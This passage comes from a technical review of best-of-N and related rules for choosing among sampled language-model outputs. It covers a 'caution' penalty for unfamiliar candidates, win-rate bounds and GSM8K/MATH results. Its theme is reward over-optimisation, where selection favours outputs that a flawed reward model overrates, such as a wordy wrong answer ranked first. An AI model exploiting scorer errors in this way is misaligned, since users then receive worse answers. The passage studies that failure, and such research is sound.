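Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that rule too conservative, because it holds back all unlikely outputs whether or not the scorer is wrong about them. They prefer to adjust each candidate's score individually:

$$s_{\text{caution}}(y) = s(y) - c\,\|P(y) - T(y)\|^2$$

$T(y)$ is the reward model's internal state at a chosen layer when it processes candidate $y$, and $P(y)$ is a second network's prediction of that state. Yu's team trained the predictor on ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions, without correctness labels. It should predict accurately for familiar kinds of answer and poorly for unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. This reverses "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, which rewards a similar error to encourage exploration.

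Applying the penalty to the five candidates with $c = 1$ cuts A's score to 0.5 and B's to 1.2, so B wins, with a quality of 8. A still scores highest for any $c$ between 0 and about 0.42. The penalty works here because A is unusual as well as overrated. If A's unfamiliarity were only 0.2, no value of $c$ would make B win.

Yu's team sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and scored them with the OpenAssistant reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

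| Questions | Reward only: best N | Reward only: N = 512 | Reward and penalty: best N | Reward and penalty: N = 512 | Penalty only: best N | Penalty only: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution scores 9.6 points higher than the plain rule at N = 512. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it compares caution's best result with the plain rule's result at N = 512. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but the table shows it falling 1.5 points after its peak.

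On the two harder sets, the penalty worked best without the reward score, so it was evidently a better scorer there than the reward model. Part of its success may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker, and ordinary answers usually complied. In one example from the paper, a wordy wrong answer that ignored the format ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. A familiar-looking answer isn't necessarily correct, so the penalty may help less on tasks where good answers are unusual.

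Selection also depends on the predictor's target and size. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model, GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A full-sized predictor matched the reward model's states about twice as closely as the small ones but did worse at selection, because it could also predict the states for strange answers.

### Whether best-of-N needs repair

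Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable verdict partly because they use win rate and partly because they measure the scorer's error differently, as the share $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ of pairs of ordinary outputs that it puts in the wrong order. Doubling all the scores changes the squared error that Huang's team use, but it doesn't change any choice or the share of misordered pairs.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N's win rate falls short of an ideal model's by at most

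$$N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N$$

where $\mathcal{E}_N$ is the part of the ideal model's probability that exceeds N times the original model's. They also prove that in the worst case no other rule can do better than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, apart from a logarithmic factor. Block is a co-author of the papers on pessimism and caution as well, so the disagreement is about yardsticks more than about schools of thought.

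Best-of-N can have a lower average quality than random selection and still beat a random output most of the time. Suppose ordinary outputs have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer ranks them perfectly. One output in 1,000 is a disaster with a quality of −100, and the scorer ranks it first. Best-of-100 then picks a disaster about 9.5% of the time. Its average quality is about −8.6, compared with 0.4 for a random pick, yet it beats a random output about 90% of the time. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward relies on similar errors on rare outputs with extreme rewards.

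Whether to use win rate or average reward depends on the application. Win rate is a sensible choice for Reddit summaries because their quality has no natural unit, evaluators only ranked them, and a bad one does little harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues defend average reward with an example from safety. A response that first refuses and then gives harmful instructions might win a comparison with one that gives them straight away, but it would still be unacceptable.

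Their experiments add a third sense in which best-of-N can be optimal. For Reddit summaries and safety prompts, they calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-N with up to 10,000 candidates came close to this limit throughout, while three common training methods fell well short. But the same reward model chose the outputs and measured the gain, so the result shows only that best-of-N moves the distribution efficiently towards high scores, which doesn't help if the scores are wrong.

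Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-N still over-optimises if N is too large, and they propose a simple variant that draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top $N/M$, rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, the choice is among the top 50. Increasing N makes the cut-off more precise without favouring extreme scores more strongly. With M = 10 and a very large pool, the variant gives 0.85 on the invented curve, better than both best-of-10 and soft selection. Among the five candidates, a random choice between the top two has an expected quality of 6.

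The variant's win-rate guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, and the authors prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a much worse win rate. But M still needs tuning, and the authors expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a large N isn't a concern.

These guarantees are weak at realistic error rates. The reward model that Scheurer's team trained in 2023 disagreed with annotators on about a quarter of comparisons. If $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 0.25, the first term of the bound reaches 1 at N = 4, and the bound then guarantees nothing because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Best-of-N often works well at much larger N, so scorers' errors in those cases must be milder than the worst case.

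### The rules applied to similarity

Hard selection gains nothing over a random pick when the scores are unrelated to quality, and the same holds for every other rule that uses only the scores. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which a rule raises or lowers the probability of output $y$. Its average over the original model's outputs is 1, so the gain in expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[w q] - \mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}[w q] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \text{Cov}(w, q)$$

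Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive this for the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches, and the same algebra applies to the other rules. If the scores are independent of quality, so is $w$, and the covariance is zero for any N, $\lambda$, $\beta$ or M. In the 2023 re-test, similarity scores were nearly independent of quality.

The embedding models in an ensemble would probably make the same errors. In Cao's headline test, nearly all the models made the same mistake about negation, so using their mean or lowest score would not have corrected it.

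Soft selection has a practical problem with cosines, which often lie close together. If the revisions' similarities to the critique run from 0.80 to 0.90, then at $\lambda = 1$ the top revision is only 1.1 times as likely to win as the bottom one. The user would need to set a much larger $\lambda$ or convert the cosines to percentiles, as Khalaf's team did.

Hedging would have been possible in 2023, using the evaluators' rankings from the re-test, converted to numbers, as the true scores. Given how similarity performed in that re-test, HedgeTune would probably have set $\lambda$ at or near zero, making the selection random or nearly random.

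Caution could fix one fault, the high score of a revision that merely copies the critique. A predictor trained on ordinary summaries should flag such a copy as unfamiliar because it doesn't read like a summary. The same penalty would miss a revision that keeps the word "committed" after the critic asked for its removal, because that revision looks like any other summary. If a penalised similarity score did beat a random pick on feedback like that of 2023, the result on BIG-Bench Hard is a reason to test the penalty alone before attributing any of the gain to similarity.
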